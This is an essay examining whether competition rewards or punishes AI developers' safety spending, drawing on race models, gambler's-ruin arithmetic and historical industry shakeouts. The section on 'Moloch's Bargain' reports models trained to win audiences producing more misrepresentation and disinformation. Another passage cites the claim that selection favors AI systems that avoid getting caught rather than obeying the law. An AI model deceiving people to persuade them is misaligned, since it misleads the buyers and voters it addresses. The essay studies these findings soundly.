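If skipping the tests led to a visible disaster only 1 percent of the time, the premium needed to deter the developer would rise to $10 billion a year. Even that figure assumes the developer has enough to lose. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose no more money if the disaster is ten times worse.

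Investors face the same difficulty as customers, even when a developer is open about the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition pushes developers to fix faults that upset customers, but distinguishes this pressure from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely, which requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. The distinction matters most for catastrophes, because a single careless developer could cause one even if the industry's average safety had improved.

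The best reply to this objection is that everyday reliability and protection against catastrophe come largely from the same work. Anthropic's executives told Kahn that Claude's reliability as a business tool is essentially inseparable from the company's emphasis on safety. If so, customers who pay for a model that follows instructions also unintentionally fund research that makes a catastrophe less likely. Paleontologists would call this hitchhiking. The argument is plausible for methods that make models follow instructions, but it doesn't apply to safeguards that customers never notice or don't want.

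Delaying a release is an example of the latter. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that the tension between safety and revenue is now about time, because models are improving faster than developers can understand their risks. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos-class model from general release because of the danger of cyberattacks, although its customers wanted it. She called telling customers about the decision "uncomfortable" and justified it by the company's mission, not by any commercial benefit.

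Anthropic also wants laws that require safety measures. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as slow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic published policy proposals alongside the essay and called for binding audits of the most advanced models. Anthropic had already supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. One of the goals in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* is to make AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law".

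Such laws could strengthen the market's incentives as well as replace them. Published protocols and audits make it easier for customers to notice a careless developer. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent cuts the premium needed from $500 million to $200 million. In a survey of research on contract enforcement, MacLeod finds that how well reputation works depends heavily on what is being sold, and that better law can often increase total output.

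This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that competition alone will protect the public from the worst harms. Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing also casts doubt on that idea, because he takes it to mean that Anthropic will slow the development of advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### What the view predicts

If the market rewards safety, careful developers should sell more, raise money more easily and leave the market less often than careless ones with equally capable models. They should also be able to charge somewhat more, since Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on a price premium.

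The theory also predicts that developers that sell to businesses will gain more from being careful than those that make their money from advertising. After a well-publicized accident, customers should move to safer rivals rather than stay with the same developer or give up on AI. The reward for safety should shrink when price wars cut into profits. Safeguards that customers value should spread through the industry faster than safeguards against rare disasters, unless the law requires the latter.

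Anthropic's own success is a poor test of these predictions because it is a single company and profit is not its only aim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of others affected by its actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with sometimes doing the right thing "at substantial cost". If the cost is real, Anthropic chose safety in those cases even though the market did not reward it.

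## The view that the market punishes spending on safety

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model pays its staff while earning nothing from it. If customers don't repay that cost, a rival that skips the tests can charge less, release sooner and attract more investment. On this view, competition shrinks careful developers and eventually drives them out.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that companies with rigorous safety procedures are slower and so risk losing to less scrupulous ones. They describe this as natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin thought natural selection would occur wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build new models from their most successful old ones and imitate their rivals' models. Hendrycks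 and his coauthors expect the process to favor systems with fewer scruples, because an AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught.

They think the same pressure acts on the companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but in 2019 it adopted a structure that allowed limited profits because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Anthropic began with safety research but later decided it had to sell products too. They conclude that the good intentions of people at these companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

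But both companies are still in business, so these examples show competition changing developers rather than eliminating them. The examples from older industries don't show elimination either. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and put its gas tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out an airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Competition may well have made Ford and Boeing careless, but neither example includes a careful rival that failed because of its care.

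Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the more hopeful idea that reckless companies will also be incompetent and so pose little threat. "Corner-cutting is often competitive," they write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and both it and Boeing are still giants. These examples show that companies can survive carelessness, but not that carelessness helps them, since both companies were already huge when the scandals broke, and smaller corner-cutters that went bankrupt are easier to forget.

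Many people inside the industry also think that competition keeps any developer from being careful alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints a July 2026 statement by 1,224 employees of leading developers, who wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei conceded that learning to steer models has some commercial benefits but predicted that the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he wrote, which is hard to reconcile with his company's claim that the market favors its approach to safety.

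Developers have a motive to blame competition, because it gives them an excuse not to slow down. A company that wanted to be careful and feared only its rivals should welcome rules that apply to every developer. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

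### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), gives the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

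A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it s × e × ε/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which gives

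s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if the result is above 1. At this point, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The model also covers the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, its formulas give the following chances of disaster.

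| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both make disaster more likely here. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, an unexpected result. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind can't do much safety work without risking its lead.

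Adding teams can also make disaster less likely. If µ is 5, skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, when teams know only their own capabilities and are half hostile, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

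The more careful team can win in the model, although it is often taken as proof that careless developers win. When no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses the same level of safety, so the race can't select for or against it. When each team knows its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety. For example, two fully hostile teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.2, and the stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.2 despite being twice as careful. If the weaker team had been equally capable and kept its low safety, it would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. Selectivity on safety is therefore negative, but the more careful team still wins because it is also more capable.

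In this model, the harm comes from how the race changes everyone's choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern among companies. When one cuts its testing, the others match it, and all end up spending less on safety than they would like while keeping about the same positions. Counting the companies that leave the market would not reveal this kind of harm.

### When developers hold back

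In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and can't respond to its rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety research until either the research or its rival catches up. In between, two equally selfish firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

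Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model in concluding that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, a team uses knowledge of its rival's strength only to decide how much to gamble, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can also use it to notice that its rival has stopped holding back.

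Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan estimates that three racing developers would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the best common pace for all three would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

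Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a published scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that developers would choose to race that fast. The model therefore can't show whether real developers face so strong an incentive. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, because they still race. If a single developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only partway. Adding developers makes each one race harder, as in most cases of the 2013 model. But if all of them published their findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common pace without a rule requiring it.

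Developers could also try to agree on a pace themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them even from joint safety testing.

How bleak these models are depends largely on what they assume the players care about. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), two rival economies care only about their own capability and their opponent's. Work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, slows them down, so both cut it to the minimum. Neither counts disaster as a loss, so they have no reason in the model to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them. They would not have this reason to hold back if a disaster hurt millions of other people but left both firms in business.

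### Harm that falls on other people

A developer that prevents harm to strangers pays for the precaution, while the strangers get the benefit. A rival that skips the precaution can spend the money on computing power or lower prices. Courts can correct this by making developers pay for the harm they cause, but only up to a point, because a firm can't pay more than it owns.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that firms that could not pay in full for the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and less reason to buy liability insurance. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm bears at most 5 percent of it.

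Suppose a safeguard costs that developer $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard reduces expected harm by $10 billion a year, so it is well worth its cost to society. But it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $500 million a year, so buying it leaves the developer $500 million a year worse off. If a shakeout then cuts the developer's value to $5 billion, the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $50 million a year. A developer with a very rich parent company would have more to lose if courts could reach the parent's assets.

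Some safeguards are expensive enough to matter. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of filters against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) cut their success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. If computing were half of a developer's total costs, that would add about 12 percent to the total, and customers who don't ask about subjects such as chemical weapons would see little benefit.

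Delaying a release can cost a developer more than running safety filters. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but held back, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic lost an early lead, which suggests that a company can lose a lot of business by being careful and still survive.

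### Models trained to win

Competition might also affect the models directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on both and picked a favorite. The researchers then trained the model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, the trained model competed against its original version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

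The table shows results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against original version | Harmful messages before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
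| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

The researchers also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Across the five harms and two models, harm increased in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even as its posts became more popular.

Some of the large percentage increases are small in absolute terms. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 percent, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9. The trained model also won only 50.1 percent of its contests, so the extra deception brought it almost no additional sales. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive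 marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56 percent). This suggests the gains in persuasion were real, but it doesn't show that deception caused them.

The experiment leaves out the forces that might make honesty profitable. The simulated customers chose between two pitches and never received the product, so they could not discover a lie, ask for a refund or warn anyone. Klein and Leffler's argument depends on buyers discovering such lies. The results are therefore most relevant to markets where buyers rarely find out that a seller misled them. The experiment also tested competition between messages rather than between developers, so a developer whose models mislead people could still lose to an honest one.

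### Cheap safety and careless laggards

The simplest reply is that safety work may cost little or even improve the product. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, does improve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could threaten civilization, warns that competition can lead developers to test less and release sooner, but accepts that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Long delays and filters that most customers never need may still put a developer at a disadvantage, so the market could reward some kinds of safety work while punishing others.

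In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that competition explains most of the recklessness. They call purely game-theoretic explanations somewhat overdone and give more weight to optimism and to engineers growing used to extreme risks. If they are right, some developers are careless because they misjudge the danger, and a careful rival may not be giving up much.

Another reply is that developers may become careless because they are already losing. In the 2013 race model, weak teams that know their own capability choose less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may pause, but a firm that is behind keeps racing. Hendrycks and his coauthors cite the pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, where the company cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, before a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people.

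Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this behavior in 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing Safe or one and a half steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe choices also brought a higher immediate payoff but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

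The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. An analysis they had not planned in advance suggested that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The evidence on being behind is fairly weak, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising in a game where unsafe moves are faster.

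If real developers behave this way, weak ones will cut safety as they fall behind and then go out of business. It would then look as if the market had punished them for cutting safety, even if the cuts had kept them in business a little longer.

### What the exits should look like

If the market punishes spending on safety, several things should follow:

- Among developers with equal capability and funding, the more careful ones should grow more slowly and exit more often. (Researchers have tested a similar prediction on workplace safety in Oregon.)
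- The penalty should be largest for safeguards that cost time or computing power and protect outsiders.
- Careful developers that survive should tend to have some other protection, such as a rich owner or unusually patient investors.
- A developer that causes a scandal should usually keep most of its customers and funding.
- A law that forces every developer to take the same precautions should help the careful ones, because their rivals would have to bear the same costs.

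The first prediction will be hard to test if careful developers respond to competition by becoming less careful, as some appear to have done by weakening their safety pledges. If developers all make the same cuts to safety, they no longer differ in it, so their exits can't show whether the market was punishing safety spending.

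## The view that survival is mostly luck and cash

A developer's survival may depend mainly on how many things go wrong in a row and how much money it has when they do. The hopeful and gloomy views both assume instead that safety affects a developer's business enough to decide whether it survives. The luck view seems to have no well-known advocate in the AI debate, so the case for it has to come from research on other companies.

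### How luck can look like merit

New firms in many industries fail rarely at first, then more often, and then less often again as they age. The later decline may happen because firms learn or because the weak ones die early, but *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* points out that neither explains the low failure rate at the start. It describes a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal that produces the whole pattern with identical firms. Each firm starts with a stock of "organizational capital" that rises or falls by a random amount in every period as demand shifts or competitors act, and the firm exits when its stock hits a lower limit.

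In a simplified version, every firm starts with three units and gains or loses one per round on the toss of a fair coin. Firms can fail only in odd-numbered rounds, starting with the third, when one in eight fails. Of the firms still operating before each later round, 10.7 percent fail in the fifth, 9 percent in the seventh and 7.7 percent in the ninth. The failure rate falls even though no firm learns anything or starts out better than the others, because the survivors tend to have accumulated more units by chance.

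Luck can also look like lasting superiority. Suppose two equally good developers start even, and each year a random shock moves the gap between them. The chance that the same developer is ahead at the end of every one of the first ten years is about 35 percent, while the chance that each is ahead at the end of exactly five is only 6 percent.

A trait can become common among the most successful firms without helping the average firm. If carelessness makes a developer's results more variable, careless developers will be overrepresented among both the failures and the biggest successes. Someone who studied only the industry's leaders would conclude that carelessness helps firms succeed.

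### Gambler's ruin

Levinthal's model is closely related to an old problem about a gambler with limited funds. Suppose a developer has enough cash for k bad rounds. In each round it gains one unit of cash with probability p or loses one with probability q = 1 − p. Let r be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its starting point. It can lose the first round, or it can win and then fall by two units, which has probability r². So

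r = q + p × r²

The solutions are 1 and q/p, and when p is above one-half the right one is q/p. To go broke, the developer has to fall by one unit k times over, so

chance of ruin = (q / p)ᵏ

If p is one-half or less, ruin is certain in the end, however much cash the developer starts with.

Suppose that spending on safety lowers a developer's chance of a good round from 0.52 to 0.51. With these invented figures, the chances of eventual ruin are as follows.

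| | Cash for 5 bad rounds | Cash for 20 bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developer (p = 0.52) | 67% | 20% |
| Careful developer (p = 0.51) | 82% | 45% |

Being careful raises the risk of ruin in both columns, but a well-funded careful developer still faces a lower risk (45 percent) than a poorly funded careless one (67 percent). With these odds, a careful developer needs about twice as much cash to face the same risk as a careless one.

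The same thing can happen across a whole industry. Suppose there are 50 careful developers, 40 of them well funded, and 50 careless ones, only 10 of them well funded. About 52 percent of the careful developers will fail, compared with 58 percent of the careless ones. From these totals alone, safety would appear to protect developers, even though it more than doubles the risk of failure for those that are well funded.

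Differences in cash can also make safety look harmful when it helps. If being careful raised p from 0.51 to 0.52, but the careful developers were poor and the careless ones rich, 67 percent of the careful developers would fail, compared with 45 percent of the careless ones.

The k in the formula is a number of rounds, not dollars, so a developer with $20 billion that loses $5 billion in a bad quarter is in the same position as one with $200 million that loses $50 million. Raising a large sum does little for survival if the developer's spending soon rises in proportion.

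The model is crude. It doesn't let developers cut costs, ask their investors for more money or find a buyer, as real ones can. It also limits every loss to one unit, so it leaves out the possibility that a single lawsuit puts a company out of business. A safeguard that prevented such a lawsuit could help a developer survive longer even if it slightly worsened the developer's odds in ordinary rounds.

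### What happened to 6,247 start-ups

Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2014), in *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, applied gambler's ruin to 6,247 British businesses that began trading in the same quarter of 2004. They followed the businesses for six years through their Barclays accounts. They expected growth to be close to random and survival to depend on the resources a business started with or gained later.

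A 2011 draft of the paper classifies each of the four years of growth for the 2,184 businesses that lasted five years as above or below the median, which makes 16 possible paths. If growth were decided by coin tosses, each path would have 6.25 percent of the businesses. The actual shares ranged from about 5.2 to 7.6 percent, and 7 percent of businesses beat the median every year.

The draft reports that all 16 shares differ significantly from 6.25 percent, but its margin of error is about seven times too small. With the usual formula, only two do. Taken together, the shares still differ from what coin tossing would produce by more than luck would easily explain, so growth was nearly random but perhaps not entirely.

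Survival was much less random. About 6 percent of the businesses with four good years closed in their sixth year, compared with roughly a quarter of those with four bad years. Businesses that started larger also had lower exit rates, which peaked about two years after opening.

But one result doesn't fit gambler's ruin. About 26 percent of the businesses that had two good years and then two bad ones closed, compared with only about 9 percent of those that had the bad years first. A gambler's chances depend on how much money he has, not on the order of his wins. Coad and colleagues also found that growth in the previous year improved a business's chances even among businesses with equal sales. One possible reason is that owners are more discouraged when sales have fallen to a given level than when they have risen to it. Investors in an AI developer could react the same way and abandon a declining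 company while it still had plenty of money.

The study also measured resources by sales, which may reflect a good product as well as luck. In *New Venture Survival and Growth*, Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that a theory based on founders' skill would also predict longer lives for larger start-ups. To tell the two theories apart, they checked whether founders' education, business experience and sources of advice predicted survival, and found that these mostly had little effect. But the measures were coarse, with four levels for education and only a yes or no for experience, so good judgment could have mattered without showing up in the results.

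Even with all their data, the researchers could not predict survival well. Their main models scored between about 0.16 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The predictions generally improved as the businesses aged but got worse around the financial crisis of 2008–09. Since every business in the study was the same age, the researchers could not be sure the crisis caused the drop.

*All grown up?* (Anyadike-Danes and Hart, 2018) tracked the 239,000 British firms born in 1998. Ninety percent were gone within 15 years. By then a firm's size at birth had almost no bearing on its risk of dying, but firms with more than five employees were half as likely to die in the next year as smaller ones. Current size therefore seems to matter more for survival than starting size.

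These businesses are very different from AI developers. Median sales in the first year of the Barclays study were £39,276, and the study suggests that gambler's ruin applies best to the newest and smallest firms, which it compares to "corks in the sea". A company with billions of dollars and thousands of staff presumably has more control over its direction. But if it stakes much of its money on a few huge training runs, its survival may still depend on luck in those few bets.

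### Is the randomness real?

Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014), in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, argued that the method can make growth look random. Splitting businesses at the median puts one that barely beat the median in the same class as one that tripled its sales. They also doubted that sales measure performance well. In their own data on employment, many firms grew briefly and then stalled, or never grew.

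They thought entrepreneurs use skill and effort to match their firm's resources to opportunities, but that this process is so sensitive to small differences that no one can predict its results. Mathematicians call this deterministic chaos.

In their reply, *Are firm growth paths random?* (2015), Coad, Frankish and colleagues added a middle category for businesses that neither grew nor declined much compared with the rest, and clarified that they considered growth close to random, not entirely random. *A replication study on growth paths of young firms* (Schneck, Werner and Wolter, 2021) repeated the three-way analysis on 895,459 young German firms. The firms were again spread almost evenly over the 81 possible paths, and only three of the ten most common paths matched those in the British data.

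The German results also give the critics some support. More than three-quarters of the paths deviated from chance in the same direction in Germany as in Britain, which suggests that some of the small departures from randomness are real. Both analyses measured performance by sales, so the German study can't resolve the objection to that measure.

Anyadike-Danes and Hart describe the exchange as ending somewhat inconclusively and note that it may often be impossible to distinguish chance from chaos using data. The difference hardly matters for forecasting which AI developers will fail, but it matters more to a founder because, under chaos, skill and effort still help produce the result.

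Firms can differ in quality even when their growth is random. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* notes that some firms have persistently lower costs than others but don't seem to grow persistently faster. A safer developer could likewise be better run than its rivals for years without growing consistently faster.

### When markets don't even select for profit

Blume and Easley identify several ways a market can fail to favor profitable behavior. If it does fail, there is even less reason to expect it to favor safety.

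The simplest reason market selection can fail to favor profitable behavior is that no firm behaves profitably, since the market can select only from what firms actually do. Another is the dividend policy that Dutta and Radner studied. The formula for gambler's ruin assumes that a winner keeps its winnings, so even good odds can't save a firm that keeps paying out its winnings.

As efficient firms expand, they also change the prices of what they buy and sell, which may make a different kind of firm more profitable. Money then flows to those firms, prices shift again, and the process may not settle down. Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones during this process.

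If investors are equally patient and can trade on every possible outcome, those who judge firms correctly should grow richer than the rest and gain more say over who gets funding, which would correct such mistakes. When investors can't trade on every outcome, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that better-informed investors choose to spend more now and save less. Though sensible, that choice can shrink their share of the wealth until the optimists decide who gets funding. This seems likely in AI, because no one can buy a security that reliably pays out after a catastrophe that destroys the financial system.

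### Three meanings of luck

People who say that survival is luck may mean that exits are unpredictable, so that nothing measured beforehand, including safety, cash and size, would help to identify which developers fail. Raup called this a field of bullets. In the gambler's ruin model, extra cash cuts the careless developer's risk of ruin from 67 to 20 percent. The model therefore contradicts this claim, although people often take it as support.

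People who hold this view may instead mean that we can predict which developers will leave the market, but not from how safe their systems are. If a developer's survival depends on its cash and owners, the pattern matches what Raup called wanton extinction.

Or they may mean that whether a firm exits depends on its cash, which it got by luck. Coad and colleagues explain how this could happen. Outside investors find it hard to judge a new business, so they treat an early win, such as a large order, as a sign of quality and provide more money. That money keeps the business going long enough to win again.

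A standard illustration uses an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If each draw adds two or more new balls, one color tends to take over, even though neither is better than the other.

In an industry like this, an analyst could use developers' cash to predict which would survive a shakeout just before it began, as in wanton extinction. Nobody could have predicted the survivors when the developers were founded, as in a field of bullets. The survivors' safety practices would then be those of whichever founders got lucky early.

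If cash decides which developers survive, a donor could keep a careful one alive by funding it, wherever its rivals' cash came from. The funding would make no difference if developers exit the market at random.

### Forecasting exits without safety

The main prediction is that safety should add nothing to a forecast of exits once the forecaster knows each developer's cash and backers. Several others follow from the models:

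- The number of months a developer can pay its bills should predict exits better than the total it has raised.
- Exits should be rare just after a developer raises money and become more common as the money runs down.
- When outside funding dries up, careful and careless developers with similar reserves should fail at similar rates.
- One year's growth should say little about the next year's.

The main prediction could come true even if this view is wrong. Suppose investors give more money to careful developers, and that money keeps them in business. Safety would then add nothing to a forecast of survival that already included cash, even though it was why those developers had the cash. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check that safety doesn't predict who raises money.

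Finding no effect would also be weak evidence that none exists, because the industry has so few firms. If ten careful and ten careless developers each had enough cash for 20 bad rounds and faced the odds in the table, being careful would more than double a developer's risk of ruin. Yet about one time in six, the careful group would have no more failures than the careless one.

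## What past technology shakeouts selected for

In the best-studied technology shakeouts, survival was not pure luck, because several things about a firm helped to predict whether it would last.

The economist Steven Klepper and his coauthors tried to identify every firm that ever entered certain young American industries, along with its dates of entry and exit, its earlier line of business and its innovations. *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* (Klepper) reports that the number of car makers fell from 272 to 9, tire makers from 278 to 43, and television makers from 105 to 21. *The Geography of Organizational Knowledge* (Klepper 2003) reports that 725 firms entered the car industry in all, and that the number of firms peaked in 1909 and was down to nine by 1941. Customers kept buying these products. *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* (Buenstorf and Klepper) notes that tire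 output grew strongly until 1929, by which time more than half of the tire makers had gone.

*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) compares the histories of the car, tire, television and penicillin industries from their commercial beginnings. In all four, some early entrants gradually came to dominate, partly through innovation.

### Head starts

Tire makers that entered before 1917 lasted 13 years on average, while those that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted seven. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of entering early, because the later firms arrived just before the shakeout and missed the good years. But age still mattered during the shakeout. Buenstorf and Klepper's estimates for 162 firms making tires in 1920 imply that a firm twice as old as another had about a 16 percent lower exit rate, after allowing for size and type of tire.

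Among car makers, early entrants began to survive at higher rates than later cohorts only after about age seven, and many AI developers are not yet that old.

Early entry also predicted which firms became industry leaders. Of the 105 firms that entered the tire industry between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leading producers, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered over the next 14 years. If every entrant had been equally likely to become a leader, a result this favorable to early entrants would occur about three times in 100,000. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered up to 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered later. The gap looks similar, but the evidence is weaker because a result like this would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

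Experience, rather than early entry, may have protected these firms. Many of the early television leaders, such as RCA, Philco and Zenith, already made radios. About 265 companies made radios when the television industry began, and the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to enter it and lasted longer when they did. Klepper considers experience with radios the main source of a television maker's competence. Firms that already knew how to build and sell electronics could enter television sooner, so early entry would be linked to survival even if it gave no protection itself.

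The car industry was different because many of its problems were new. Firms founded by former senior employees of the leading car makers were among the most successful, and did at least as well as companies that moved in from carriages, bicycles or engines. Anthropic's founders similarly came from OpenAI. On Klepper's account, the company would have had good prospects whatever its views on safety, so its success is weaker evidence that customers reward safety than it might seem.

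### Why early size feeds on itself

Klepper's explanation starts from the fact that a discovery costs the same to make however many units a firm sells. In his model, a firm's profit in one period is

profit = (p − c + a × g(r)) × q − r − cost of growing

where p is the price, c is a unit cost that all firms share, q is the number of units sold and r is spending on research. The term a × g(r) is the amount by which research lowers the firm's own unit cost. It depends on the firm's skill at research, a, and each extra dollar of research helps less than the one before. The firm pays r once but gets the saving on every unit.

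Suppose research saves a car maker 0.1 × √r dollars per car. A firm that sells 1,000 cars does best by spending $2,500 on research, which cuts its costs by $5 a car. A firm that sells 10,000 cars does best by spending $250,000, which saves it $50 a car. After paying for the research, the small firm is $2.50 a car better off and the large one $25. (The figures are invented, but any form of research with diminishing returns would give the larger firm a reason to do more of it.)

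If the price starts out equal to the shared cost and then falls $10 below it, the large firm still makes $15 a car, while the small one loses $7.50. The small firm can't quickly grow to its rival's size, because rapid growth is expensive in the model.

The shakeout follows from this. At first the price is high enough for capable newcomers to enter at a small size. As firms grow, the price falls until even the most capable newcomer would lose money, and entry stops. The larger firms keep growing, the price keeps falling relative to costs, and the smallest and least capable firms leave.

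Imitation does not stop a shakeout. Klepper assumes that every firm can copy last period's innovations for free, but large firms keep their advantage because they can afford the next improvement. Large AI developers could likewise have a lasting advantage even if their rivals catch up within months.

The model also allows for bad luck. A capital shortage or a management failure can temporarily raise a firm's costs, and the firm exits if the increase is larger than its profit per unit. An increase of $10 a car would force out the small firm in the example but not the large one. This resembles gambler's ruin, except that the size of the shock a firm can survive depends on its earlier growth and research rather than on chance.

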